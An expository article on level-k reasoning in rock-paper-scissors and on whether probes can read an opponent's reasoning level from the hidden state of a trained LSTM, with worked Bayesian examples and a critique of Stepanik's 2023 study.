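# Reading an opponent's level of reasoning from the hidden state of a recurrent network

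## Levels of reasoning, recurrent networks and probes

Game theorists describe players by quantities that the record of a game doesn't show, such as the number of steps a player reasons ahead of an opponent. Some researchers have asked whether neural networks trained only to predict moves come to represent these quantities. Stepanik (2023), in *LSTM model predicting outcome of strategic thinking task exhibits representations of level-k*, trained a network on rounds of rock-paper-scissors and found that a much smaller network could work out an opponent's level of reasoning from the trained network's internal state. This finding doesn't establish whether the trained network's predictions depended on that information, which is harder to determine.

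### Thinking a step ahead

Ana and Ben are playing many rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and Ana has thrown rock in most of the recent ones. Ben notices and throws paper, which beats rock. But Ana has guessed that Ben would notice, so Ana throws scissors and wins the round. Ben reasoned one step beyond Ana's habit, and Ana reasoned two. If Ben had also foreseen the scissors, the right throw would have been rock, the same throw Ana had been making out of habit. We can therefore tell little from a single throw about how many steps the player reasoned.

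Level-k models make this precise. A level-0 player follows a simple habit, such as favoring one move or choosing at random. Players at higher levels choose a best response, which is the move with the highest expected payoff given what they expect the opponent to do. A level-1 player plays the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player plays the best response to a level-1 player, and so on. Ben played at level 1 and Ana played at level 2.

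Rock is move 1, paper is move 2 and scissors is move 3. Each move beats the one before it, and rock beats scissors. A win pays 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If an opponent throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, then rock earns s − p on average, paper earns r − s, and scissors earns p − r. Against an opponent who throws 40 percent rock, 25 percent paper and 35 percent scissors, paper beats the most frequent move but earns only 0.05 a round, because it loses so often to scissors. Rock earns 0.10 and is the best response. Many people seem to skip this calculation. *Behavior in Strategic Settings* (2019), a study of rock-paper-scissors on Facebook, compared the standard level-k model with a naive version in which players just try to beat the opponent's most frequent throw, and the naive version fitted more of the players.

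In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. The only equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is for both players to choose each move with probability one third, regardless of what has happened before. As *Formalizing Opponent Modeling with the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game* (2021) points out, a player who cycles from rock to paper to scissors plays each move equally often but is still easy to beat. Against a truly random player, every move earns zero on average, so an opponent gains nothing by reasoning further. However, random play also earns nothing extra against an opponent with a habit.

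Level-k models grew out of experiments in which people did not play the equilibrium. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) studied a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two thirds, one step of reasoning from 50 leads to about 33 and two steps to about 22, while the equilibrium is 0. When the fraction was a half or two thirds, almost half of the first choices were near the numbers reached by one or two steps, and nobody chose 0. In *On Players Models of Other Players*, Stahl and Wilson (1995) likewise sorted players by their model of other players, using games with three moves for each side.

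The cognitive hierarchy model is closely related to level-k. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) propose that a player who takes k steps of reasoning responds to a mixture of all the lower steps, in the proportions in which they occur among players, whereas a level-k player responds only to level k − 1. They assumed that the number of steps follows a Poisson distribution and found that an average of about 1.5 steps fits many games. At that average, a two-step player believes that 40 percent of opponents take no steps and 60 percent take one, while a level-2 player believes that every opponent is at level 1. In *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) stress that players in models like these respond rationally to their beliefs. They depart from equilibrium because their beliefs rest on too simple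 a picture of other people.

The Facebook study estimated that experienced rock-paper-scissors players used level 0 for about 74 percent of throws, level 1 for 18.5 percent and level 2 for 7.7 percent. The large level-0 share doesn't prove that players were naive, because the category also includes players who randomised as the equilibrium requires. Level-2 players also had to remember their own past throws, because the application showed only their opponent's. A player who always used level 2 would have won 42.7 percent of throws and lost 27.7 percent, compared with 35.1 and 32.6 percent for a player who always used level 1. Most people mixed levels, so a level describes a stretch of play better than it describes a person. An experimenter who wants to know the true level for certain would do better to program an opponent that stays at one level.

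Matching pennies is an even simpler game, in which two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. The matcher wins a point from the other player if the coins agree and loses a point if they differ. In equilibrium, both players choose each side half the time. Levels work as before. If the other player favours heads, a level-1 matcher shows heads, and a level-2 opponent foresees this and shows tails.

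A player's level of reasoning is a latent strategic variable, a fact about the player that shapes their moves but never appears in the data. Skill at chess is another example. An observer has to infer such a variable from play, which requires some memory of earlier rounds.

### Networks that carry a state from round to round

A recurrent network supplies that memory. It keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, and updates the list after every round. Write x for the round just played and h for the hidden state. The new state is then a fixed function of the old state and the latest round:

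$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

In rock-paper-scissors, x can be a list of nine numbers, one for each possible pair of throws, with a 1 for the pair that occurred and 0 for the rest. A final layer turns the hidden state into a probability for each possible next move. Training adjusts the numbers inside F and the final layer, called weights and biases, so that the moves players made receive high probability. Even if the opponent's level is not among the inputs or the targets, a network can predict both level-1 and level-2 opponents better by responding differently to each, because they will often make different throws after the same history.

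Stepanik used a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which keeps a second list called the cell state, c, alongside the hidden state. Its update, with the biases for each line merged into one, is

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + g_t \odot i_t\\
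h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here W and U are tables of learned weights and b is a list of learned biases. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The forget gate, f, sets how much of each stored number the cell state keeps from one round to the next. The input gate, i, sets how much of the new material, g, enters the cell state. Some descriptions also call g a gate. The output gate, o, sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state, which the final layer receives.

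If one entry of an LSTM's cell state is 0.8 at the start of a round, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the new material is −0.4, the entry becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.52. With the output gate at 0.5, the matching entry of the hidden state is 0.5 × tanh(0.52), or about 0.24. When the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, a number in the cell state can last almost unchanged for many rounds, so an LSTM can carry evidence from early in a game to its end.

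A gated recurrent unit, or GRU, does the same job with fewer parts. It has no separate cell state and only two gates. The reset gate sets how much of the old hidden state goes into computing a candidate replacement, n, and the update gate, z, blends old and new:

$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot n_t$$

A GRU that keeps 90 percent of an old number takes 10 percent of the new one, whereas an LSTM sets the two shares independently.

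### Reading the hidden state with a probe

A hidden state of 50 numbers has no labels on it. To find out whether it contains a given variable, researchers freeze the network, run it on many games, record its hidden states, and train a small separate model to predict the variable from them. The small model is a probe. Its simplest form is

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b)$$

For three possible levels, Wh + b is a list of three scores, each a weighted sum of the hidden numbers plus a constant. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives three probabilities that add up to one. With 50 hidden numbers, the probe has 150 weights and three constants to learn. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers because they take a reading at some point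 in the network without changing it.

Fitting a probe requires examples with known answers, which is one reason to use programmed opponents. The researcher fits W and b on some of the games, the training data, and measures accuracy on the rest, the test data. Without this split, a probe with enough weights could score well by memorising its examples. For a recurrent network, splitting the data by whole games is safer than splitting it by rounds, because the hidden states of neighbouring rounds are similar and a test round could have a near copy in the training data.

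A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the values in the hidden state. A nonlinear probe adds one or more layers of its own, so it can find information that a linear probe misses, but it can also compute things that the network did not. Suppose that in matching pennies a hidden state stores only each player's last choice, as 1 for heads and −1 for tails. The matcher wins if the two numbers agree, which no weighted sum of them can determine. A nonlinear probe can learn to compare them and identify the winner perfectly, even though the network stored only the choices and never compared them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish a property that is computable from a representation from one that the representation encodes in any meaningful sense. They advise starting with simple probes. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reports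 an argument for the opposite choice, which is that the most powerful probe gives the best estimate if the aim is to measure how much information about a variable the representation contains.

For an opponent's level, the total amount of information in the hidden state is less interesting than whether a weighted sum can extract it. The hidden state is computed from the moves, so it cannot contain more information about the level than they do, but the network can rearrange that information so that a weighted sum is enough. Alain and Bengio saw this in ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. A linear probe on the input pixels misclassified 99 percent of test images, and a probe on the last block of layers misclassified 31 percent, although the later layers could not have contained more information about the image than the pixels did. A good linear score for level likewise suggests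 that the network has already done some of the inference, provided the score beats suitable baselines, such as a probe on an untrained network.

### Encoded and used

A variable is encoded if a probe can recover it from the hidden state, and it is used if changing that encoding changes the output as expected from the variable's meaning. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), however, would restrict the claim that a model encodes something to cases where the model also uses it.

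In an invented game of rock-paper-scissors, Ana has lately thrown mostly rock and Ben mostly paper, and a network has to predict Ben's next throw. At level 1, Ben answers Ana's rock with paper again. At level 2, Ben expects Ana to answer his paper with scissors, so he throws rock. If the network's hidden state contains a number v that is 0 when Ben plays at level 1 and 1 when he plays at level 2, a probe on v recovers his level without error.

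Suppose that network A computes its prediction only from a running count of Ben's throws. It gives rock, paper and scissors the scores 0, 2 and 0, which softmax turns into a 79 percent probability of paper. No later calculation uses v, so changing v from 0 to 1 by hand leaves the prediction the same. Network B holds the same v and gives the same scores when v is 0, but raising v to 1 adds 3 to the score for rock and subtracts 3 from the score for paper. The prediction becomes 94 percent rock, which is what Ben would throw at level 2. A probe scores perfectly on both networks, but only B uses the level to make its prediction. If the change had only flattened the prediction to a third for each move, it would have shown that B depends on v for something, but not that B uses v as a level.

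Networks similar to network A occur in practice. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could accurately read the count from the parts of the hidden state that belonged to the objects, but replacing those parts did not affect the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacements flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. Probe accuracy can mislead in either direction, so *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses for further tests.

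Changing v by hand is an intervention, a deliberate change to the hidden state while the network runs, made to see what happens to the output. Real networks seldom keep a variable in one convenient number, so researchers usually work along a direction, such as the list of weights w that a probe has learned. Steering adds a multiple of w to the hidden state. Erasure removes whatever part of the hidden state lies along w:

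$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Patching copies part of the hidden state from one run into another, for example from a game against a level-2 opponent into a game against a level-1 opponent. If the predicted throw changes to the one that a level-2 opponent would make, the copied part carried information that the network uses.

A null result is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues warn that a network may hold the same information in a second place, so erasing one copy changes nothing, and that erasure can leave traces behind or damage other variables. The probe can also cause a null result. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows that random noise in a finite sample gives even directions the network ignores a slight correlation with the target, and that a probe fitted by ordinary least squares can decode the variable well while pointing in a direction that has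 little effect when a researcher intervenes on it. It proposes penalising large probe weights and setting the strength of the penalty by how well interventions along the resulting direction work, not by how accurately the probe decodes.

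## What an ideal observer would infer from the moves

An ideal observer knows how each level plays and how common each level is. It uses Bayes' rule to compute the posterior, which is the probability of each level given the moves so far. No predictor that sees the same moves can do better on average, so the posterior is a useful standard for judging what a probe finds in a network's hidden state.

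### The move each level makes

Suppose level-0 players always repeat a favourite move. Ana's favourite is a and Ben's is b. With the moves numbered 1 to 3 as before, the best response to move x is x + 1, counting modulo 3 so that 1 comes after 3.

At level 0, Ben plays his favourite, b. At each higher level, he plays the move that beats what Ana would play one level below. At level 1 he expects her favourite, a, and plays a + 1. At level 2 he expects b + 1 and plays b + 2. At level 3 he expects a + 2 and plays a + 3, which is a, because three steps round the circle lead back to the start. At level 4 he expects b and plays b + 1. At level 5 he expects a + 1 and plays a + 2. At level 6 he expects b + 2 and plays b + 3, which is b, so the sequence starts again.

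| Ben's level | Ben's move | Ana favours rock, Ben paper | Ana favours rock, Ben scissors | Both favour rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | b | paper | scissors | rock |
| 1 | a + 1 | paper | paper | paper |
| 2 | b + 2 | rock | paper | scissors |
| 3 | a | rock | rock | rock |
| 4 | b + 1 | scissors | rock | paper |
| 5 | a + 2 | scissors | scissors | scissors |

Ben's move at level k is therefore k steps on from his own favourite if k is even, and k steps on from Ana's if k is odd. The steps repeat every three levels and the starting favourite every two, so the full pattern repeats every six. It repeats every three only when the two favourites are the same (a = b), because level 0 gives Ben's favourite and level 3 gives Ana's.

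In this game, a level-4 player's move is indistinguishable from a level-1 player's only in rounds where the favourites coincide. Stepanik makes the claim without this restriction and extends it to higher levels. But in Stepanik's equations, odd levels start from the opponent's past moves and even levels from the player's own, so level 1 plays a + 1 and level 4 plays b + 1. If the levels repeated every three, level 3 would also be indistinguishable from level 0, and there would be little reason to give them separate places in the prior, as Stepanik does.

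Two of the six levels produce each move, so a single throw never identifies Ben's level. Which levels share a move depends on the favourites. Level 0 shares its move with level 1 in the first example in the table, with level 5 in the second and with level 3 in the third. An observer who sees enough rounds with different favourites can therefore tell all six levels apart.

### Updating on Ben's throws

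Now suppose that Ben plays at one of the levels 0 to 3 and that each is equally likely at first. He throws his level's move with probability 0.9 and each of the other two moves with probability 0.05. After a throw m, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of level k:

$$P(k \mid m) = \frac{P(m \mid k)\,P(k)}{\sum_j P(m \mid j)\,P(j)}$$

If one level predicted the throw and another didn't, the odds of the first relative to the second are multiplied by 0.9/0.05, or 18. To keep the example short, a player's favourite is that player's last throw. Ana throws rock every time, and Ben threw paper just before the first round.

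| Round | Levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 predict | Ben throws | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | paper, paper, rock, rock | rock | 2.6% | 2.6% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| 2 | rock, paper, scissors, rock | scissors | 0.3% | 0.3% | 94.2% | 5.2% |
| 3 | scissors, paper, paper, rock | paper | 0.02% | 0.3% | 99.4% | 0.3% |
| 4 | paper, paper, rock, rock | paper | 0.3% | 5.2% | 94.2% | 0.3% |

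In round 1, levels 2 and 3 both predict rock, so Ben's rock makes both more likely but can't separate them. Only level 2 predicts his scissors in round 2, which raises its probability to 94 percent. In round 3, levels 1 and 2 both predict the paper he throws, so the odds between them stay at 324 to 1, and level 2 gains only at the expense of levels 0 and 3. In round 4, Ben slips, or perhaps changes level, and throws the paper that levels 0 and 1 predict. That single throw returns level 2 to 94 percent, its probability after round 2.

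### Lock-in and switching

Levels 0 and 2 never predict the same throw, since b and b + 2 always differ. If Ben makes 15 throws that fit level 2, the odds against level 0 grow to 18 to the 15th power, or about 6.7 billion billion to one. If he then drops to level 0, the odds return to even only after 15 throws that fit level 0. Stepanik calls this the "Bayesian trap".

The trap comes from assuming that Ben's level never changes. Suppose instead that the observer considers only levels 0 and 2 and allows a 2 percent chance, before each round, that Ben has switched between them. The probability the observer gives level 0 then never falls below about 0.1 percent, however long Ben has played at level 2, and the possible switch raises it to 2.1 percent before the next throw. The first throw that fits level 0 raises it to 28 percent, the second to 88 percent and the third to 99 percent. With four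 levels, and the 2 percent split among the three Ben could switch to, the same three throws raise it to about 11, 70 and 98 percent, provided that no other level predicts them.

Because this observer is flexible, a single stray throw when Ben has only slipped can also raise its probability for the wrong level to 28 percent. Whether the flexibility is worth this error depends on how often opponents really switch levels. The switching observer follows Bayes' rule and recovers from a level change as fast as the LSTM does, within a few rounds, although Stepanik counts the LSTM's quick recovery as evidence against Bayesian updating.

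Recurrent networks can learn this kind of flexibility. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, trained networks to predict strings of zeros and ones from a biased coin whose bias changed at hidden moments. The ideal predictor for this task averages over many possible sets of change points. On 10,000 new strings of 256 symbols, an LSTM predicted as well as the ideal predictor and adapted quickly after each change. It learned to allow for changes without being programmed with Bayes' rule, because the training strings contained them and allowing for them improved its predictions.

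### Why good prediction needs something like a posterior

The best prediction of Ben's next throw is an average of what the levels predict, weighted by the posterior:

$$P(m \mid \text{history}) = \sum_k P(m \mid k)\,P(k \mid \text{history})$$

A recurrent network carries information from earlier rounds only in its hidden state. If the best prediction differs between two histories, the network must have a different hidden state after each to predict as well as possible in both cases.

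To match the ideal observer, a network must sometimes keep two histories in different states even when they call for the same next prediction. Suppose that Ana last threw rock and Ben paper, so levels 2 and 3 both predict rock. After one history the posterior is 90 percent level 2 and 10 percent level 3, and after another these are reversed. Rock has a probability of 90 percent in both cases. If Ben and Ana then both throw rock, level 2 predicts scissors next and level 3 predicts rock. Scissors now has a probability of 81.5 percent after the first history and 13.5 percent after the second. A network that had put both histories in the same state could not make these two different predictions, because the same state and the same new round always lead to the same next state.

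Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) generalise this idea in *Computational Mechanics*. They group histories together only if they give the same probabilities for every possible future, and call the groups causal states. Any coarser grouping gives worse predictions for some histories. According to *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025), a predictor built on causal states also stores less information than any other optimal predictor. In rock-paper-scissors, the posterior and the two favourites together contain all the past information that helps predict Ben's future throws, so a network that predicts perfectly must hold something equivalent to them.

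A network could store something equivalent to the posterior in many forms. If Ben's level is fixed and all levels start out equally probable, the network only needs to count how many of his throws each level predicted. The posterior for level k is proportional to 18 to the power n, where n is the count for that level. A linear probe that multiplies each count by the natural logarithm of 18 (about 2.89) and applies softmax would recover the posterior exactly, even though the network never multiplied probabilities.

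The argument gives no reason for a network to separate levels that always predict the same moves, as levels 0 and 3 would if the players' favourites always coincided. It also applies only to the best possible predictor, and a network with a short memory can predict almost as well. In the worked example, two throws were enough to raise the probability of level 2 to 94 percent, so an observer who remembered only the last few rounds would lose little accuracy. Genewein and colleagues proved that a model without memory can't in general match the ideal predictor. The same holds for any model limited to a fixed number of past steps, although they expect longer memories to give much better approximations. Finally, a network can behave like the ideal predictor only if some setting of its weights produces that behaviour and training finds that setting.

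### Belief states in trained networks

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs with ideal solutions on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks, each 20 steps long. In one task, the network predicts the tosses of a coin with unknown bias, and the ideal predictor needs only the numbers of heads and tails so far. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal solutions. The researchers then fitted another network to translate the states of one system into states of the other, and checked whether the translated states gave the same outputs. The translation worked well from the LSTM to the ideal solution but not always in the other direction. The researchers suspect the LSTMs stored more than they needed. For example, the sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave an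 LSTM in two different states.

Mikulik and colleagues also found that the states of untrained networks often translated into the ideal states about as closely as the states of trained ones. They suggest that an untrained recurrent network tends to have a different state for every history, so its state preserves a record of all its past inputs.

Later experiments used hidden Markov models. Such a model moves among a few hidden states at random and emits a symbol at each step. An opponent who occasionally changes level is much like one, with the level as the hidden state and the throw as the symbol, except that the throw also depends on the favourites. An observer's belief is a list η of probabilities, one for each hidden state, and after a symbol x it becomes

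$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

For each pair of hidden states, the table T for symbol x gives the probability of emitting x and moving from the first state to the second. The symbol **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. For a two-level opponent, this is the switching observer's calculation.

With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The beliefs an observer can reach form a pattern called the belief-state geometry, which for some processes is a fractal. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict the symbols of such a process. A transformer looks back over the whole sequence, whereas a recurrent network carries one state forward. A weighted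 sum of 64 of the transformer's internal numbers reproduced the fractal, including for histories the researchers hadn't used to fit the weights. When they shuffled the beliefs among the histories, the fitted pattern collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

Their second process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. It has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol, so it tests whether a network separates histories that differ only in what they predict further ahead. The transformer did separate them, and distances between its internal states closely followed the distances between beliefs, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. Differences in next-symbol predictions gave an R² of only 0.31. This information was spread over several layers, and a probe on any single layer missed it. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the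 network computes its beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule. They mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves this task without encoding the beliefs linearly, so the theory alone doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will succeed.

*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) extended the experiment to LSTMs, GRUs and simpler recurrent networks. Linear probes recovered the belief geometry from all of them after training, but did poorly on untrained networks. For the LSTMs and transformers, the angles between the recovered beliefs were almost exactly correct, with an R² of at least 0.99. The beliefs of an observer who remembers only the last three symbols fitted less well. On one process that the researchers followed through training, the probe's error fell by more than 80 percent in the first 20 to 40 passes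 through the data, as the network's prediction error also fell. The translation between states in the study by Mikulik and colleagues was nonlinear, so it could do some of the inference itself, which may explain the apparent conflict between that study's results and the poor results for untrained networks here.

These results show that networks encode beliefs, but the best evidence that a network uses them comes from language models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available models strings of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly invented. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 symbols. After that, linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the probes did clearly better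 than the next-symbol probabilities alone could explain.

The researchers then replaced the belief encoded in the hidden state at the last ten positions with the belief from a different history. In the later layers, this moved the models' predictions towards those that the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief did not. However, a belief always includes a prediction of the next symbol, and that part alone may have caused the change. It is still unclear whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions. In rock-paper-scissors, the rest includes how probability is split between two levels of reasoning that currently predict the same move.

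### How people track an opponent's level

People who play repeatedly against the same opponent face the same problem as the ideal observer. In *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026) present CHASE (Cognitive Hierarchy Assessment), a model of how people solve this problem, which they tested on 553 participants. Stepanik trained the LSTM on games from the same Zurich laboratory.

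CHASE first estimates what each player would do out of habit. Every move m has an attraction A, which the model updates after each round:

$$A_{t+1}(m) = A_t(m) + \alpha\,\bigl(I_t(m) - A_t(m)\bigr)$$

I is 1 for the move the player just made and 0 for the others, and α sets how fast the influence of old moves fades. If all three attractions start at 0.33 and α is 0.3, throwing paper raises paper's attraction to 0.53 and lowers the other two to 0.23. A level-0 player chooses by a softmax of the attractions, so frequent recent moves are more likely but not certain.

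For higher levels, the model calculates the expected payoff of each response to these probabilities and applies softmax again, once for every step of reasoning. The reasoning starts from the player's own habit for even levels and from the opponent's for odd ones, as in the six-level cycle. CHASE then uses each observed move to update the player's belief about the opponent's level by Bayes' rule. The player considers only levels below a personal maximum, κ, so someone with κ = 3 considers levels 0, 1 and 2. Another parameter, γ, sets how strongly the player reacts to the evidence. Finally, the player averages the predictions for the different levels, weighted by the belief, and chooses a noisy best response. Two more parameters control the noise and the weight of losses.

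The model also measures how much a player's belief B changes in a round:

$$\mathrm{BU}_t = \sum_k B_t(k)\,\log\frac{B_t(k)}{B_{t-1}(k)}$$

For the ideal observer watching Ben, this belief update is 0.49 in round 1, when the observer learns a lot, and 0.04 in round 3, when the throw mostly confirms what the observer already believes.

Participants played variants of rock-paper-scissors against each other or against bots that stayed at level 0, 1 or 2 for a block of 40 rounds. CHASE explained their choices better than the rival models, which included learning from rewards and responding to the opponent's most frequent moves. In the pooled data, the probability that CHASE was the most common model among participants rounded to 1. The researchers had built the bots from a simplified version of CHASE, which may have favoured CHASE in games against bots, but it was also clearly the best model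 when people played each other.

More than 95 percent of participants adapted to the bots, and about 80 percent adapted successfully to all three levels. On average, participants scored above chance against every level, but their scores fell as the level rose. For 79 percent, the best-fitting κ was 3, the value needed to outwit a level-2 opponent. This is deeper reasoning than one-off games usually reveal, perhaps because 40 rounds against an unchanging opponent give people time to learn. CHASE resets its beliefs at the start of each block, so it can't capture lock-in from one opponent to the next.

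Buergi and colleagues also scanned 50 participants with functional magnetic resonance imaging and used data from 48. They trained a decoder on the brain activity of all but one person and tested it on the remaining person. Its estimates of the belief updates correlated with those from CHASE at 0.82 on average, and at 0.67 in a separate group of 47 people without retraining. The result held after controlling for surprise, reward and time trends, the last of which mattered because belief updates shrink over a block and a decoder could do well just by tracking time. The level at which a participant was playing was harder to decode, with 43 percent accuracy from activity during feedback, against 33 percent by chance.

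Belief updates can't be observed directly, so the decoder learned to predict estimates of them from CHASE, a model fitted to each participant's choices. The correlations therefore show that brain activity follows the quantity CHASE computes. As with a probe on a network, they don't show that changing this activity would change the participant's next move.

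## An LSTM trained on rock-paper-scissors

Stepanik's LSTM learned to predict the next throw of a programmed opponent. After the first few rounds of a block, small classifiers applied to its hidden state correctly identified the opponent's level in more than 99 percent of test cases, although the level was never among the LSTM's inputs or targets.

### The games and the network

The games came from an experiment in Christian Ruff's laboratory at the University of Zurich. A hundred people each played six blocks of 40 rounds in a brain scanner. The experimenters told them they were playing another person, but the opponent was a bot. It stayed at level 0, 1 or 2 for a whole block, with two blocks at each level. In some rounds the bot played a random move instead, to keep participants from getting used to it, and how often it did this depended on how well the participant was playing.

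In Stepanik's description, the level-0 bot throws each move with a fixed probability. The level-1 bot uses counts of the participant's recent throws, and the level-2 bot uses counts of its own.

Some rounds were missing from several blocks, so Stepanik cut the games into series of 36 rounds. He encoded each round as nine numbers, one for each possible pair of throws. The network used eight consecutive rounds to predict the bot's throw in the ninth, so each series yielded 28 training examples. The LSTM had 50 hidden units. Accuracy fell with fewer units and did not improve with more units or extra layers.

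On test data, excluding rounds in which the bot threw at random, the LSTM correctly predicted 92 percent of the bot's throws, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Stepanik also used the model to predict the participant's next throw, with 59 percent accuracy, and both players' throws together, with 44 percent accuracy, compared with 11 percent for guessing. If the model's errors on the two players were independent, it would predict both throws correctly about 54 percent of the time. The joint figure may be lower because it includes the random rounds, which Stepanik mentions excluding only for the bot's throws, or because nine outcomes are harder to learn than three.

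Stepanik attributes the high accuracy on the bot to its throws being entirely deterministic once the level is fixed. That can't be quite right for a level-0 bot that chooses at random. If the three levels contributed equally to the score and the LSTM predicted levels 1 and 2 perfectly, it would still need 76 percent on level 0 to reach 92 percent overall, so the level-0 bot must have been very predictable too. In the later study by Buergi and colleagues, from the same laboratory, the level-0 bot tends to repeat its recent throws, and a similar bot here would explain the 92 percent.

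An accuracy of 92 percent is hard to reach without taking the level into account in some way. In the simplified game where each player has a favourite move, levels 0, 1 and 2 lead to three different throws when the favourites coincide, so a predictor that knows the favourites but not the level is right a third of the time. When the favourites differ, two of the three levels lead to the same throw, and the predictor can be right two thirds of the time. If all combinations of favourites are equally common, that averages 56 percent. The LSTM did much better, so its predictions very probably depend on information that distinguishes the three bots. Stepanik did not test whether this is the same information the classifiers found.

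### What the classifiers recovered

Stepanik trained a separate classifier for every time step from 0 to 34. Each classifier was a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer, and its input was the LSTM's 50 hidden values at that step. It output a probability for each of the levels 0 to 3, which Stepanik calls the classifier's confidence. Stepanik expected confidence in the true level to start at 0.25, as in a Bayesian model with a uniform prior over the four levels, and to rise towards 1 over the rounds.

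The results looked much like that. Average confidence was close to 0.25 at step 0 and high within a few steps. The test set held 120 blocks, 40 at each level, so an accuracy above 99 percent at any one step means at most one mistake. With one mistake in 120, the true accuracy could still be about 95 percent, which would also be very good.

The classifiers were less confident when the bot played at level 0. Stepanik attributes this to the level-0 bot's random choices, which sometimes match what a higher-level bot would throw. In some test cases, the classifiers strongly favoured level 2 after a single step and only later moved to the correct answer, level 0.

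For three test blocks, Stepanik plotted the classifiers' confidence alongside the posterior from the Bayesian level-k model, and the two developed similarly. However, the classifiers produce this confidence, not the LSTM. A classifier trained this way learns how often each level occurs with a given hidden state. If the hidden state merely preserved the recent moves, a good enough classifier could itself work out something close to the posterior from them. The same rising curves could therefore appear even if the LSTM only stored moves and never estimated a level.

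The starting value of 0.25 is odd. The bot never played at level 3, so a classifier fitted to these blocks should learn to give level 3 almost no probability. With nothing else to go on, it should give about one third to each of the other levels. More exactly, let q be the average probability that the classifier gives to level 3. If the hidden state contains no information about the level and levels 0, 1 and 2 are equally common, the average confidence in the true level is

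$$\frac{1-q}{3}$$

This equals 0.25 only if q is also 0.25. Random guesses among the three real levels would not lower the average, because a third of them would be right.

The classifier for step 0 may have barely changed from its random starting weights, which would give all four levels similar probabilities. But the classifiers for later steps gave very confident predictions, and learning to rule out a level that never occurs is easier than learning to tell the others apart. Alternatively, Stepanik may have added simulated level-3 games to the training data or plotted the model's prior as the first point of each curve. In any case, the starting value is weak evidence that the LSTM itself assigns equal probability to four levels at the start, since nothing in its training involved a fourth.

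Stepanik could also decode the level from the LSTM's cell state and the activity of its gates, and calls this unsurprising because these are all nonlinear transformations of the hidden state. An LSTM actually computes its hidden state from the cell state and the output gate. Still, all of these quantities derive from the same moves, so decoding the level from each adds little independent evidence.

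No single hidden unit seemed to represent the opponent's level. Stepanik saw no obvious order in plots of all 50 units and concluded that the information lies in combinations of units, possibly nonlinear ones. Inspecting plots by eye is a weak test, though, because a unit's average activation could differ reliably between levels and still look erratic from round to round if the unit also responds to the particular throws. The classifiers also don't show whether the combination has to be nonlinear, because Stepanik did not report a linear probe for comparison.

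The game's symmetry is one reason to expect messy units. If both players replace rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock throughout a block, every throw changes but the bot's level stays the same. The level therefore depends on how each throw relates to earlier ones. Stepanik suggests looking for units that keep the network's performance steady under this relabelling and checking whether they differ from units that represent the level.

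A classifier may have used the participant's play as well as the bot's rule to identify the bot's level. The inputs include the participant's throws, and participants adapt to the bot, so their play differs from one level to another. In the study by Buergi and colleagues, participants' wins minus losses fell by about 6 per 100 rounds with each additional level, or roughly 2 over a series of 36 rounds. That difference is too small to identify the level reliably, but the participant's choice of throws could be much more informative.

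### A change of level halfway through

To see how the hidden state responds to a new level, Stepanik joined parts of two blocks by the same participant. Rounds 0 to 17 came from a block in which the bot played at one level, and rounds 18 to 34 from a block at another level. Stepanik ran the LSTM on the combined series and applied the classifiers. Their output was uncertain for a short period after the change, then identified the new level with high confidence. The published plots show averages over all test cases for two of the transitions, from level 0 to level 1 and from level 2 to level 0.

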